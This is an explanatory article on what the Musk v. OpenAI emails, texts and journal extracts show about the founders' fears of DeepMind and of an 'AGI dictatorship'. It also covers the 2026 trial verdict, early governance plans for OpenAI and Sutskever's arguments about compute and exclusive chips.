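# The OpenAI founders' private fears of an AGI dictatorship: what the Musk v. OpenAI documents show

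## What are the founders' emails, and how did they become public?

The founders' emails are private messages that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman exchanged between 2015 and 2018, when they were starting the AI laboratory OpenAI and then arguing over who should run it. They wrote about who would be first to build an AI as capable as a person and what one company or one man might do with it. The collection also includes text messages, notes of a phone call and pages from Brockman's private journal. It became public because Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024 and both sides then began publishing old messages that helped their case.

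OpenAI, now best known for ChatGPT, opened on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit. Three weeks earlier, Musk had told Brockman that announcing $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. The nonprofit received far less. OpenAI (2024), in a post titled *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, put the total at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The laboratory was also small, with 55 staff in July 2017. It added a for-profit arm in March 2019, a year after Musk left.

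DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, was the rival the founders had most in mind. Google bought it in 2014, so it already had Google's money and computers when OpenAI opened. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and head, appears in the messages as "Demis".

### The people

Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX throughout these years and co-chaired OpenAI with Altman until February 2018. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complained that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash. Altman, who had proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015, was then president of Y Combinator (the "YC" of the emails), a Silicon Valley firm that funds start-ups. He is now OpenAI's chief executive.

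Brockman, who signs as "gdb", handled much of the hiring and daily management and is now OpenAI's president. Sutskever, who had come from Google, led the research and wrote many of the technical arguments in the collection, including the estimates of how much computing power AGI would need.

A fifth person, Shivon Zilis, also appears often. She acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI from July to September 2017, while the founders negotiated over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company (the "2017 talks"). Brockman would text her an account of a meeting with Musk, and she would text back what Musk seemed to want. Some of the evidence on Musk's bargaining position is therefore second-hand, and Zilis herself hedged it in places ("I am guessing he intended..."). She later joined OpenAI's board and stepped down as Musk prepared to launch his AI company, xAI, in 2023. She also has children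 with Musk, as *Business Insider* revealed in 2022.

### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. No such system existed when the founders were writing, but they did not treat it as a remote prospect. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. The founders saw the question of who would control AGI as one about the company they were already running.

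A decisive lead is a lead in AI so large that rivals could no longer resist what the leader chose to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage".

A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability within days or months, too fast for others to respond. It matters here because it could turn a small head start into a decisive lead. A laboratory six months behind can copy the leader and catch up if AI improves slowly, but it may not have time if the jump takes a week.

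Sutskever used the term "hard takeoff" in an email of 2 January 2016, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the messages. A correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published copy, had sent Musk a blog post arguing that giving AI research away could be dangerous. Sutskever summarized the worry for the others, writing that someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware might use the published work to build an unsafe AI, which would then undergo a hard takeoff. Because the scenario was another writer's, the email does not show that Sutskever expected a hard takeoff himself, but he took the possibility seriously enough to conclude that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

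### Five releases

The messages came out in five batches over about two years, and in each case somebody with a stake in the lawsuit decided what to include.

OpenAI was the first to publish emails, on 5 March 2024, five days after Musk sued. They appeared in the post with the donation figures. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, three of the four correspondents, are among its named authors. The post quotes four email exchanges. In one, Musk forwards, with approval, a suggestion that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". In another, he answers "Yup" when Sutskever tells him that OpenAI need not share its science for ever. OpenAI was arguing that Musk had known about and wanted the changes he was now suing over.

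The second batch came from Musk, as exhibits to his court filing of November 2024. An exhibit is a numbered document that a party files with the court or shows at trial. That month Musk also added Microsoft and the investor Reid Hoffman as defendants, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The *OpenAI Email Archives* open with Altman's message of 25 May 2015, in which he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and said it would be good for someone other than Google to develop the technology first. He added that the technology could belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". That statement seems useful to Musk's case, since he says he gave money to a charity.

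OpenAI answered on 13 December 2024 with a much longer post, OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. It presents emails and text messages from 2015 to 2018 in a timeline with OpenAI's commentary. The dated messages are more useful than the commentary. In March, OpenAI had written that it and Musk decided on a for-profit in "late 2017", but the December post dates the agreement to that summer. The texts support the summer date, at least for when the subject came up. On 13 July 2017, Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit "may not be the right one now".

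The December post also includes the full text of the email that contains the phrase "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever sent it to Musk on 20 September 2017, signed "Greg & Ilya", to warn him about the power that his own proposed terms would give him. Press accounts have credited the phrase to Musk and dated it to 2016, but in the published messages it comes from Sutskever and Brockman. The mistake is understandable, because Musk wrote something similar in February 2016, when he told Brockman that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The 2017 email also mentions Musk's fear that DeepMind's Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship.

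The fourth batch, in January 2026, was more personal. Musk's lawyers had obtained Brockman's journal through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and quoted short passages from it in a filing. One passage, from 6 November 2017, reads "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". The founders used "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a stated public mission (in law, a public benefit corporation). Musk's lawyers presented the line as proof of a secret plan. OpenAI replied on 16 January with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints longer stretches of the same entry, along with notes of a September 2017 call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. These are also extracts, and one has a visible cut in the middle.

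OpenAI tried to keep the rest of the journal private. When authors and newspapers suing it over copyright asked for the journal a few weeks later, OpenAI told a New York judge that the request was a "severe invasion of privacy", Law360 reported in February 2026.

The last batch is the exhibits from the trial itself, in April and May 2026. Lawyers for both sides chose what to offer, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on what the jury could hear. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* counts hundreds of exhibits, more than 20 witnesses and 11 days of live testimony. The judge refused to let Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, tell the jury that AGI might wipe out humanity, and she barred the word "extinction" because it would be prejudicial. The trial produced many documents about OpenAI's structure and money, but it was poorly suited to showing whether the founders'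 fears had been reasonable.

### The lawsuit and the verdict

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, then brought the federal case on 5 August 2024. He claimed that OpenAI had taken his donations as a charity and then turned itself into a business. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the central claim before trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she called the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that the donations had no conditions.

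Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. The trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims, which the judge had moved ahead of the rest because of their public importance:

- breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI and its leaders misused money given for a charitable purpose;
- unjust enrichment, meaning that they profited from doing so;
- aiding and abetting the breach, which Musk brought against Microsoft.

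He had given $38 million. He wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, and OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk happened before the cut-off dates. The American Bazaar gives these as 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates are exactly three and two years before Musk filed the federal case, and the third is three years before he added Microsoft to it in November 2024.

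The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). It made no finding on whether Altman and Brockman had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit or broken such a promise, so the verdict does not prove that the founding promises were kept or that they were never made. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the decision "technical". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, was pleased with the result but conceded that it did not resolve whether his clients had stayed true to the mission.

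The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she immediately accepted its verdict and ruled on the same ground. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims "are dismissed as untimely". The claim that Microsoft aided a breach also failed, because it depended on the dismissed claims.

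Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Based on reporting up to July 2026, it is safer to describe the appeal as announced than as pending, although some headlines said he had already appealed. A losing party in federal court normally has to wait until the judge has dealt with every claim in the case before appealing, and many of Musk's claims were still open, along with counterclaims. Molo told reporters that he expected to ask for the judge's approval to appeal early. Eight days after the verdict, Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, described Musk's team as still preparing.

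The rest of the lawsuit, in which Musk accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking competition law, is also unresolved. Gonzalez Rogers put those claims on hold indefinitely in April 2025 (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). In July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider them, but Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubt the claims will get far because the judge is skeptical. If they go ahead, more of the founders' papers may become public.

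## Why did the founders fear DeepMind?

Musk was describing DeepMind as a danger before OpenAI had a name. In November 2015, he suggested to Altman that they call it "Freemind". He liked the name because it implied digital intelligence "freely available to all", which he called "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The exchange became Exhibit 12 at the trial, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

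The ring comes from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where it gives its owner power over everyone else. Musk was accusing DeepMind of wanting to put AGI under a single controller. He wanted the new laboratory to be an independent nonprofit working instead toward strong AI "distributed widely to humanity". He seems to have meant it, since in the same exchange he offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla, saying that if he believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". But in the passages The Verge quotes, he gives no example of anything DeepMind had done to deserve the comparison.

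### The February 2016 emails

Three months later, on 19 February 2016, Musk told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He wrote that it would likely pass 10 percent within two to three years, though maybe not 50 percent. The only reason he gave was DeepMind's resources.

This is a loose estimate. Musk did not define "a deep mind", although Sutskever's answer about "full human level AI" suggests that they were both thinking of something like AGI. Musk also told the others that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so he may have deliberately guessed high. DeepMind did not build AGI by 2019, but that is weak evidence against an estimate of slightly more than one in ten.

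Sutskever's reply the same morning was more measured. Musk had expressed surprise that the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts". Sutskever answered that solving concepts would not be enough. Researchers also had to work out how a system could learn from unlabeled data, carry what it learned from one task to another, and keep learning throughout its life, and they were "doing pretty badly with language" too. Nobody could build AI yet, he wrote, "because we lack key ideas". He thought large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than the top people who produced the ideas. He did not dispute Musk's percentages, but if he was right about the importance of ideas, DeepMind's researchers were a bigger reason to worry than Google's money.

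That helps explain why so much of what the founders wrote about DeepMind concerns hiring. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" "to try to kill it". He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The "one mind to rule the world" email, of 22 February 2016, is also about pay. Brockman had asked how far OpenAI should go to match offers from Google and Facebook. In his answer, which *OpenAI Email Archives* has in full, Musk told him to go higher, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind", and added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

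Musk wrote his most famous line about DeepMind just after midnight, to persuade a colleague to spend more on salaries, not to give a considered account of what DeepMind believed. But the line closely matches what he had written to Altman in November, when pay was not the issue, so it was probably his settled opinion.

It is less clear whose mind Musk meant by "one mind". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* interprets the phrase as a reference to Hassabis. But three days earlier Musk had used "a deep mind" to mean the AI itself, and "one mind" could just as well mean a single AI system in charge of everything. If so, Musk was not accusing Hassabis in the email of wanting to be a dictator.

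### Three different fears

The ambiguity matters because the founders had at least three worries about DeepMind, and their messages often run them together:

- Google would own AGI, and nobody else would be strong enough to compete with it.
- Hassabis would control AGI personally.
- Google's leaders did not care whether humans stayed in charge at all.

These fears call for different remedies. Making DeepMind independent would have eased the worry about Google but worsened the one about Hassabis. Neither a strong competitor nor a new owner would obviously help if the machines themselves took over.

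The worry about Google is the easiest to defend because it does not assume that anyone had bad intentions. Musk testified at trial that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He exaggerated, but the imbalance was real. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes a dinner in Palo Alto at which Musk and Altman decided that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations, because the many could keep one another in check. In April 2016 Musk told an aide, for a reply to *The New York Times*, that AI's power should be "not controlled by any one company or person" and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

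The worry about Hassabis was more personal. In testimony reported in Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Brockman said that Musk brought Hassabis up "many, many times" and was "fixated" on him. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at one dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman was a defendant and had good reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails support the claim that he was fixated.

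These first two fears are in tension because Hassabis worked for Google. If Google owned AGI, its leaders could overrule or dismiss him, so he could become a dictator only if they let him or if he took the system from them. He might manage to take it if, for example, he alone had working control of a system that was already too powerful to switch off. Musk did not describe any such route in the 2015 and 2016 emails.

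### The quarrel with Larry Page

The third fear goes back to an argument between Musk and Larry Page, Google's co-founder and his friend of more than a decade. As Isaacson tells it, Musk said at a party that AI systems without safeguards might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness. He said that would be the next stage of evolution, and that a conscious machine would be as valuable as a conscious person. He called Musk a "specist" (usually "speciesist"), someone biased toward his own species. Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human.

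Musk gave the jury a harsher version in April 2026. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk then said that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. He went on to ask what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source nonprofit," according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

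A person could believe that machines may surpass us and that their minds would count as much as ours, and still be horrified by the idea that human extinction would be fine. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the Page story "oft-told", and by 2026 Musk was telling it in a lawsuit where it supported his account of why he gave money. Isaacson's milder version, published before the suit, is probably more reliable on what Page said, though Isaacson was writing Musk's biography and had close access to him.

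The closest account we have of Page's side comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), he recalls Page making a "passionate" argument that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that people should "let the best minds win", according to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. So the disagreement Musk describes was real. Page thought machines might rightly succeed us, and he headed the leading AI company, which gave anyone who wanted humans to stay in charge reason to worry.

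The sources disagree about when the quarrel took place. Isaacson puts it at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) puts it at his 44th birthday party, also in Napa, in July 2015. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified that a meeting took place in 2015.

The date of the quarrel affects Musk's claim about why OpenAI exists. Altman proposed a laboratory outside Google in May 2015, and Musk accepted his outline on 24 June ("Agree on all"). A quarrel in July would have come too late to be the reason, so the 2013 date fits the claim better. Musk and Page may also have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk kept raising the subject during their late-night conversations.

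Page's vision also doesn't fit well with the "one mind" accusation. In the July 2015 version of the story, he described a utopia in which humans merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence compete for resources. That future might be terrible for people, but nobody would rule it. Musk worried both that Google would produce one all-powerful mind and that Page, its co-founder, would welcome unrestrained competition among many. Either could be a good reason to want a rival to Google, but only the first involves dictatorship.

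Musk testified in a September 2025 deposition that his friendship with Page ended when Sutskever left Google for OpenAI, not when they quarreled. He said that Page, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had done "everything they could" to keep Sutskever, and that Page stopped speaking to Musk after Sutskever left.

### Musk's attempt to stop the sale of DeepMind

Musk had once been on good terms with Hassabis too. They met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited him at SpaceX's rocket factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, because machines could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to dispose of people. Musk thought about this in silence for almost a minute, Isaacson writes, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to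 monitor its work.

At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and a friend, the investor Luke Nosek, tried to raise money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis over Skype. Musk argued that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014, for a reported $400 million to $650 million.

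In that call, Musk feared Page, not Hassabis. He was asking Hassabis not to let Google acquire DeepMind, and staying independent would have left Hassabis with more control over its work. By 2016, Musk was treating a DeepMind victory as a disaster in itself. Something may have changed his opinion of Hassabis in between, or he may have come to see DeepMind and Google as one opponent.

Hassabis refused and chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind. It looked doubtful that Musk could raise the money without the support of the investor Peter Thiel. The reviewer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise enough, though with difficulty. The reviewer also finds Musk's old fear of corporate control strange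 to read about now that he has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate, and wonders whether some of that fear was specific to Google.

### DeepMind's side

As a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, Hassabis obtained a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported in 2014 that he was also setting up a board to consider the dangers of AI. Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member. The council met once, at SpaceX, with Page, Hassabis and Google's chairman Eric Schmidt among those present, and Musk came away thinking it was worthless.

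TIME reported in 2025 that the military pledge was gone and that Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. This is some of the best evidence for the fear that Google would control AGI, though it came too late for the founders to have used it. It also counts against the idea that Hassabis would rule, because the limit he had asked for on Google's use of his technology did not last.

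The trial also revealed that Hassabis had challenged OpenAI's founders directly, within weeks of the launch. The unredacted copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that he was the redacted correspondent who warned Musk on 2 January 2016. Hassabis told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous", and asked for his counter-arguments. The published thread contains the founders' discussion among themselves but no reply to Hassabis.

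The email is evidence against the charge that DeepMind's leaders were indifferent to safety. It is consistent with Hassabis's 2012 warning to Musk, which came before any of Musk's warnings to Page in Isaacson's account. The email's position also suited Google, which had a commercial interest in keeping its research closed. A few months later, Brockman told Musk that Google's "policy people" wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong.

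Nando de Freitas, who had reported directly to Hassabis as a senior researcher at DeepMind, rejected the founders' portrayal of the company in their emails. "Most of what is said about DeepMind in these letters is absolute rubbish," he wrote in November 2024 (The Decoder, 2024). He described his colleagues as scientists who were trying to understand intelligence and do good with it, and he complained that DeepMind had opened its laboratories to Musk and the others, who "abused our openness". De Freitas was defending his old team, but unlike Musk, he had seen it from the inside.

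Hassabis's own public remarks have been more general. In April 2026 he described a "gnawing feeling" that the commercial race mattered less than "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" (Fortune, 2026), which he expected to be "very hard". He has also called for a standards body within the US government to oversee the leading laboratories. These remarks leave open who would have controlled AGI if DeepMind had built it in 2018, when no such body existed.

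### Is there evidence that Hassabis planned to rule?

The released documents show that the founders suspected Hassabis of planning to rule the world or take personal control of AGI, but none contains evidence that he had such a plan. When Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in September 2017 that they shared his worry about Hassabis, they gave no new facts to support it.

The most specific allegations come from Zilis. On 16 February 2018 she told Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and that it felt irresponsible not to try. Musk doubted that he could do so "in a meaningful way". Zilis also passed on stories from Altman and others about people around Hassabis. Some of them supposedly used private Twitter messages because they thought he might spy on their email, and part of his "inner group" supposedly met in a London coffee shop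 without their phones to talk away from him. This is third-hand gossip, and even if true, it shows only that his staff did not trust him. That is a reason not to want him in sole charge of AGI, but it is not evidence that he planned to seize power.

The phrase "one mind" probably had some basis, though. Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best developers together, according to the *Book review*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has described a similar plan, in which DeepMind would use Google's lead to get the safeguards right. In his telling, OpenAI's founders "torpedoed" the plan because they did not trust Hassabis with so much power. Kokotajlo was not at OpenAI in 2015 and cites the leaked emails, so his account, reported by Windows Central, does not independently confirm what the founders thought. But the plan would explain how two sides that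 both talked about safety came to see each other as the danger.

A single AGI project would have no close rival, so it could slow down and test its work, but everyone else would have to trust whoever ran it. Musk thought that was a worse problem than the pressure to race, which OpenAI increased by giving DeepMind a competitor. Hassabis could have wanted a single project for entirely good reasons and still have frightened people who expected to be outside it.

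The absence of proof against Hassabis is only limited evidence in his favor, because Google was not a party to the lawsuit and the published messages come overwhelmingly from its competitors. The founders also met him in settings that left no transcript. Musk wrote to Brockman and Sutskever in 2016 that one dinner with Hassabis had been "extremely alarming". But in the public part of that email, Musk was alarmed by how far behind OpenAI was: "they are playing the Super Bowl and we are playing the Puppy Bowl".

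## Did the founders want a decisive lead for OpenAI?

Wanting a rival to DeepMind could mean several things. Someone who feared Google might have been content with a second strong laboratory to balance it, or might have wanted that laboratory to win by a margin nobody could close. The founders' messages mix four aims:

- being first to build AGI, even if others follow soon afterward;
- keeping pace with the leader, so that no single laboratory has AGI to itself;
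- holding a decisive lead, which rivals could no longer contest;
- deciding what people may do with AGI once it exists.

A person can have one of these aims without the others. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Being first would give OpenAI a decisive lead only if nobody could catch up in time, as in a hard takeoff. Keeping pace is nearly the opposite of a decisive lead, because it works only if nobody, including OpenAI, has one.

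### Altman's plan in 2015

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, it seemed to him good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He thought a project at Y Combinator could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

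Altman's argument is weak where it moves from "AI is coming anyway" to "we should build it". Even if nobody can stop AI, a new laboratory with many of the best researchers would probably make it arrive sooner. Altman did not discuss that drawback, or say why Google would be a bad winner. His comparison with the Manhattan Project is also awkward. He may only have meant a concentrated effort by the best scientists, but that project was a race for a weapon, and it left one government as the weapon's sole owner for four years. Altman did promise to "aggressively support all regulation", which would be odd if he hoped to escape everyone else's control.

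On 24 June he wrote, more specifically, that the laboratory should "create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". So six months before the laboratory opened, one of its founders had written that its purpose was to be first. He also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View.

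A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk accepted this plan the same night, replying "Agree on all".

Altman wanted AI to spread power among individuals, but his plan gave the final say to five rich men from the technology business. He included some safeguards. The head of research probably would not sit on the board, and the researchers' bonuses would come from Y Combinator stock, so they would have no financial reason to push a particular invention. But Altman's email contains no limits on the five themselves, and he did not say who could remove them or what would happen if they disagreed. While curing a disease would not need the board's approval,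 its authority over unclear cases would have covered most of the cases that matter, such as whether to let an army use the system.

In Altman's defense, somebody has to hold a new technology before anyone can distribute it, and five people are harder to corrupt than one. The email was also an early plan for a laboratory that had no staff yet. Altman may have expected governments to take over some of the decisions, since he planned to publish a letter about regulation once the project had started.

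The board looks more worrying if the first AGI would have given its owner a decisive lead, because the board's five members could then have overruled any government. If several laboratories had built AGI at about the same time, theirs would have been one influential board among several. Altman did not say which he expected. He wrote down two of the four aims, being first and deciding how AGI would be used, but it isn't clear whether he had noticed that together they might amount to a third aim.

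### The "second key"

By October 2015 the plan had changed. According to The Verge's summary of Exhibit 7, an exchange between Altman and Musk, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first two members, and they might add three more over the following year. Gates had not yet committed money, though Altman hoped to have him "locked down next week". Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

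The phrase suggests a safe or a missile launch that requires two people to turn their keys. A second key would only let the board block a release, which is a weaker power than Altman had proposed in June. It is also an odd safeguard against the danger that worried Musk most, because a laboratory that built a very powerful AI and used it privately would not need to release anything, and so would never need the safety board's key.

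On 20 November Altman proposed writing a similar rule into the bylaws of what he was then calling "YC AI". The board of directors would have to consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Altman, Musk and Sutskever would be the first directors and would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The board still had five seats, as in June, but the insiders would now choose the outsiders. Musk objected in an email that the laboratory should be independent of Y Combinator and that the pay arrangements gave people muddled incentives, but he did not object there to a handful of people holding the veto.

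Brockman's messages from the same period are closer to the idea of keeping pace. Two days later he told Musk that he hoped OpenAI would shift the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". In March 2016 he asked Musk to look over answers he had drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired*, and Musk replied, "Sounds good." One answer was that if many AI agents had "about the same capabilities", they could keep any one bad actor in check.

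Brockman was writing for a magazine, so he had reason to choose the most attractive version. But it is a real theory of safety. If the protection comes from many agents being about equally capable, any laboratory that pulled far ahead, including OpenAI, would remove that protection, however good its intentions.

### Sutskever's case for more computers

At first, leading the field was a distant hope. On launch day Musk told the new staff that their rivals had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", though he liked the odds. He was less optimistic a year later. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He added that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people felt less urgency. The email, Exhibit 559, shows that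 Musk doubted the nonprofit seven months before the 2017 talks because OpenAI was losing to a competitor.

Sutskever instead thought that OpenAI needed more computers. He explained why in an update to Musk on 12 June 2017, which OpenAI published in December 2024.

A laboratory can use a large cluster of computers to run many experiments at once or to run one very big experiment quickly. Sutskever wrote that until recently only the first had been practical. Google could try more ideas than a university, but it could not run a much larger experiment in a reasonable time, so the university could compete. Then several research groups worked out how to use hundreds of chips for one experiment, so they could run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that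 the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

As the minimum cluster grows, fewer organizations can afford one, which is bad for anyone who wants many equal competitors. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks, within a month or two. Musk told him to find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

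### The email of 12 July 2017

A month later, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer email with the subject line "The business of building AGI". His argument has five steps:

1. Neural networks are an old and simple idea that turned out to be right. They needed modern hardware to work.
2. Breakthroughs come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. If training takes longer, researchers struggle to keep the problem in their heads, and if it takes less time they just build a bigger model. So the speed of the computers limits what anyone can discover.
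3. Some key ideas for AGI are still missing, including how a system can use its understanding of one thing to learn another. But with enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, researchers will find the right algorithms.
4. Hardware for deep learning will become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years. (That multiplies to somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 times.)
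5. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment could therefore use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take a further two to four years.

Taken literally, this puts AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest.

Most of the argument depends on the third step, for which Sutskever gave little support. He appealed to history, but there are few historical examples, and all of them come from problems much easier than AGI. In February 2016 he had told Musk that ideas mattered more than clusters, but now he expected the ideas to follow once the clusters were large enough. He still insisted that AI was not simply "a hardware game" and compared it to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

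The change matters for the question of a decisive lead because a laboratory can buy chips and, with the right contract, keep others from buying them. Nobody can reliably buy the next great idea, and researchers who have one tend to publish it or take it to another job.

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million up front and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. That would still have left Google Brain with 20 times as many. He also wanted OpenAI to have "the best AI results each year" and to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially, but he believed AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

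OpenAI's first post about Musk, in March 2024, said it realized in early 2017 that it would need "billions of dollars per year". The July email describes smaller needs in the near future. The two accounts may be compatible, because if spending rose exponentially toward a total of just under $10 billion, the last few years could easily have cost billions each.

### The plan for exclusive chips

The last item on Sutskever's list was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and he described two options. An engineer, whose name OpenAI blacked out, said he could build a four-chip card within two years. Sutskever thought the card would roughly match the next version of Google's AI chip, and that with enough of them OpenAI would be on "an almost equal footing with Google". The other option was Cerebras, a chip start-up whose design he considered "far ahead" of both the card and Google's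 chip. If the Cerebras chips were real, he wrote, exclusive access to them would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition".

The four-chip card would have let OpenAI keep pace with Google, but Sutskever preferred the option that would leave Google behind, on terms that kept Google from buying the same chips. His comparison to physics highlights this exclusivity, because physicists share their largest accelerator, which belongs to CERN, an organization run jointly by more than twenty countries.

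The next day, he and Brockman discussed with Musk a "reverse merger" involving Cerebras, according to Brockman's texts to Zilis. On 20 July, Sutskever listed negotiating merger terms with Cerebras among OpenAI's next tasks. Musk seems to have approved of the general direction. On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever thanked him for pushing OpenAI to build custom hardware.

The exclusive deal apparently never happened. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that OpenAI should be able to test the Cerebras chip in August and that Cerebras planned to give others remote access in September. That would have given OpenAI about a month's head start on testing, which is far less than an overwhelming advantage.

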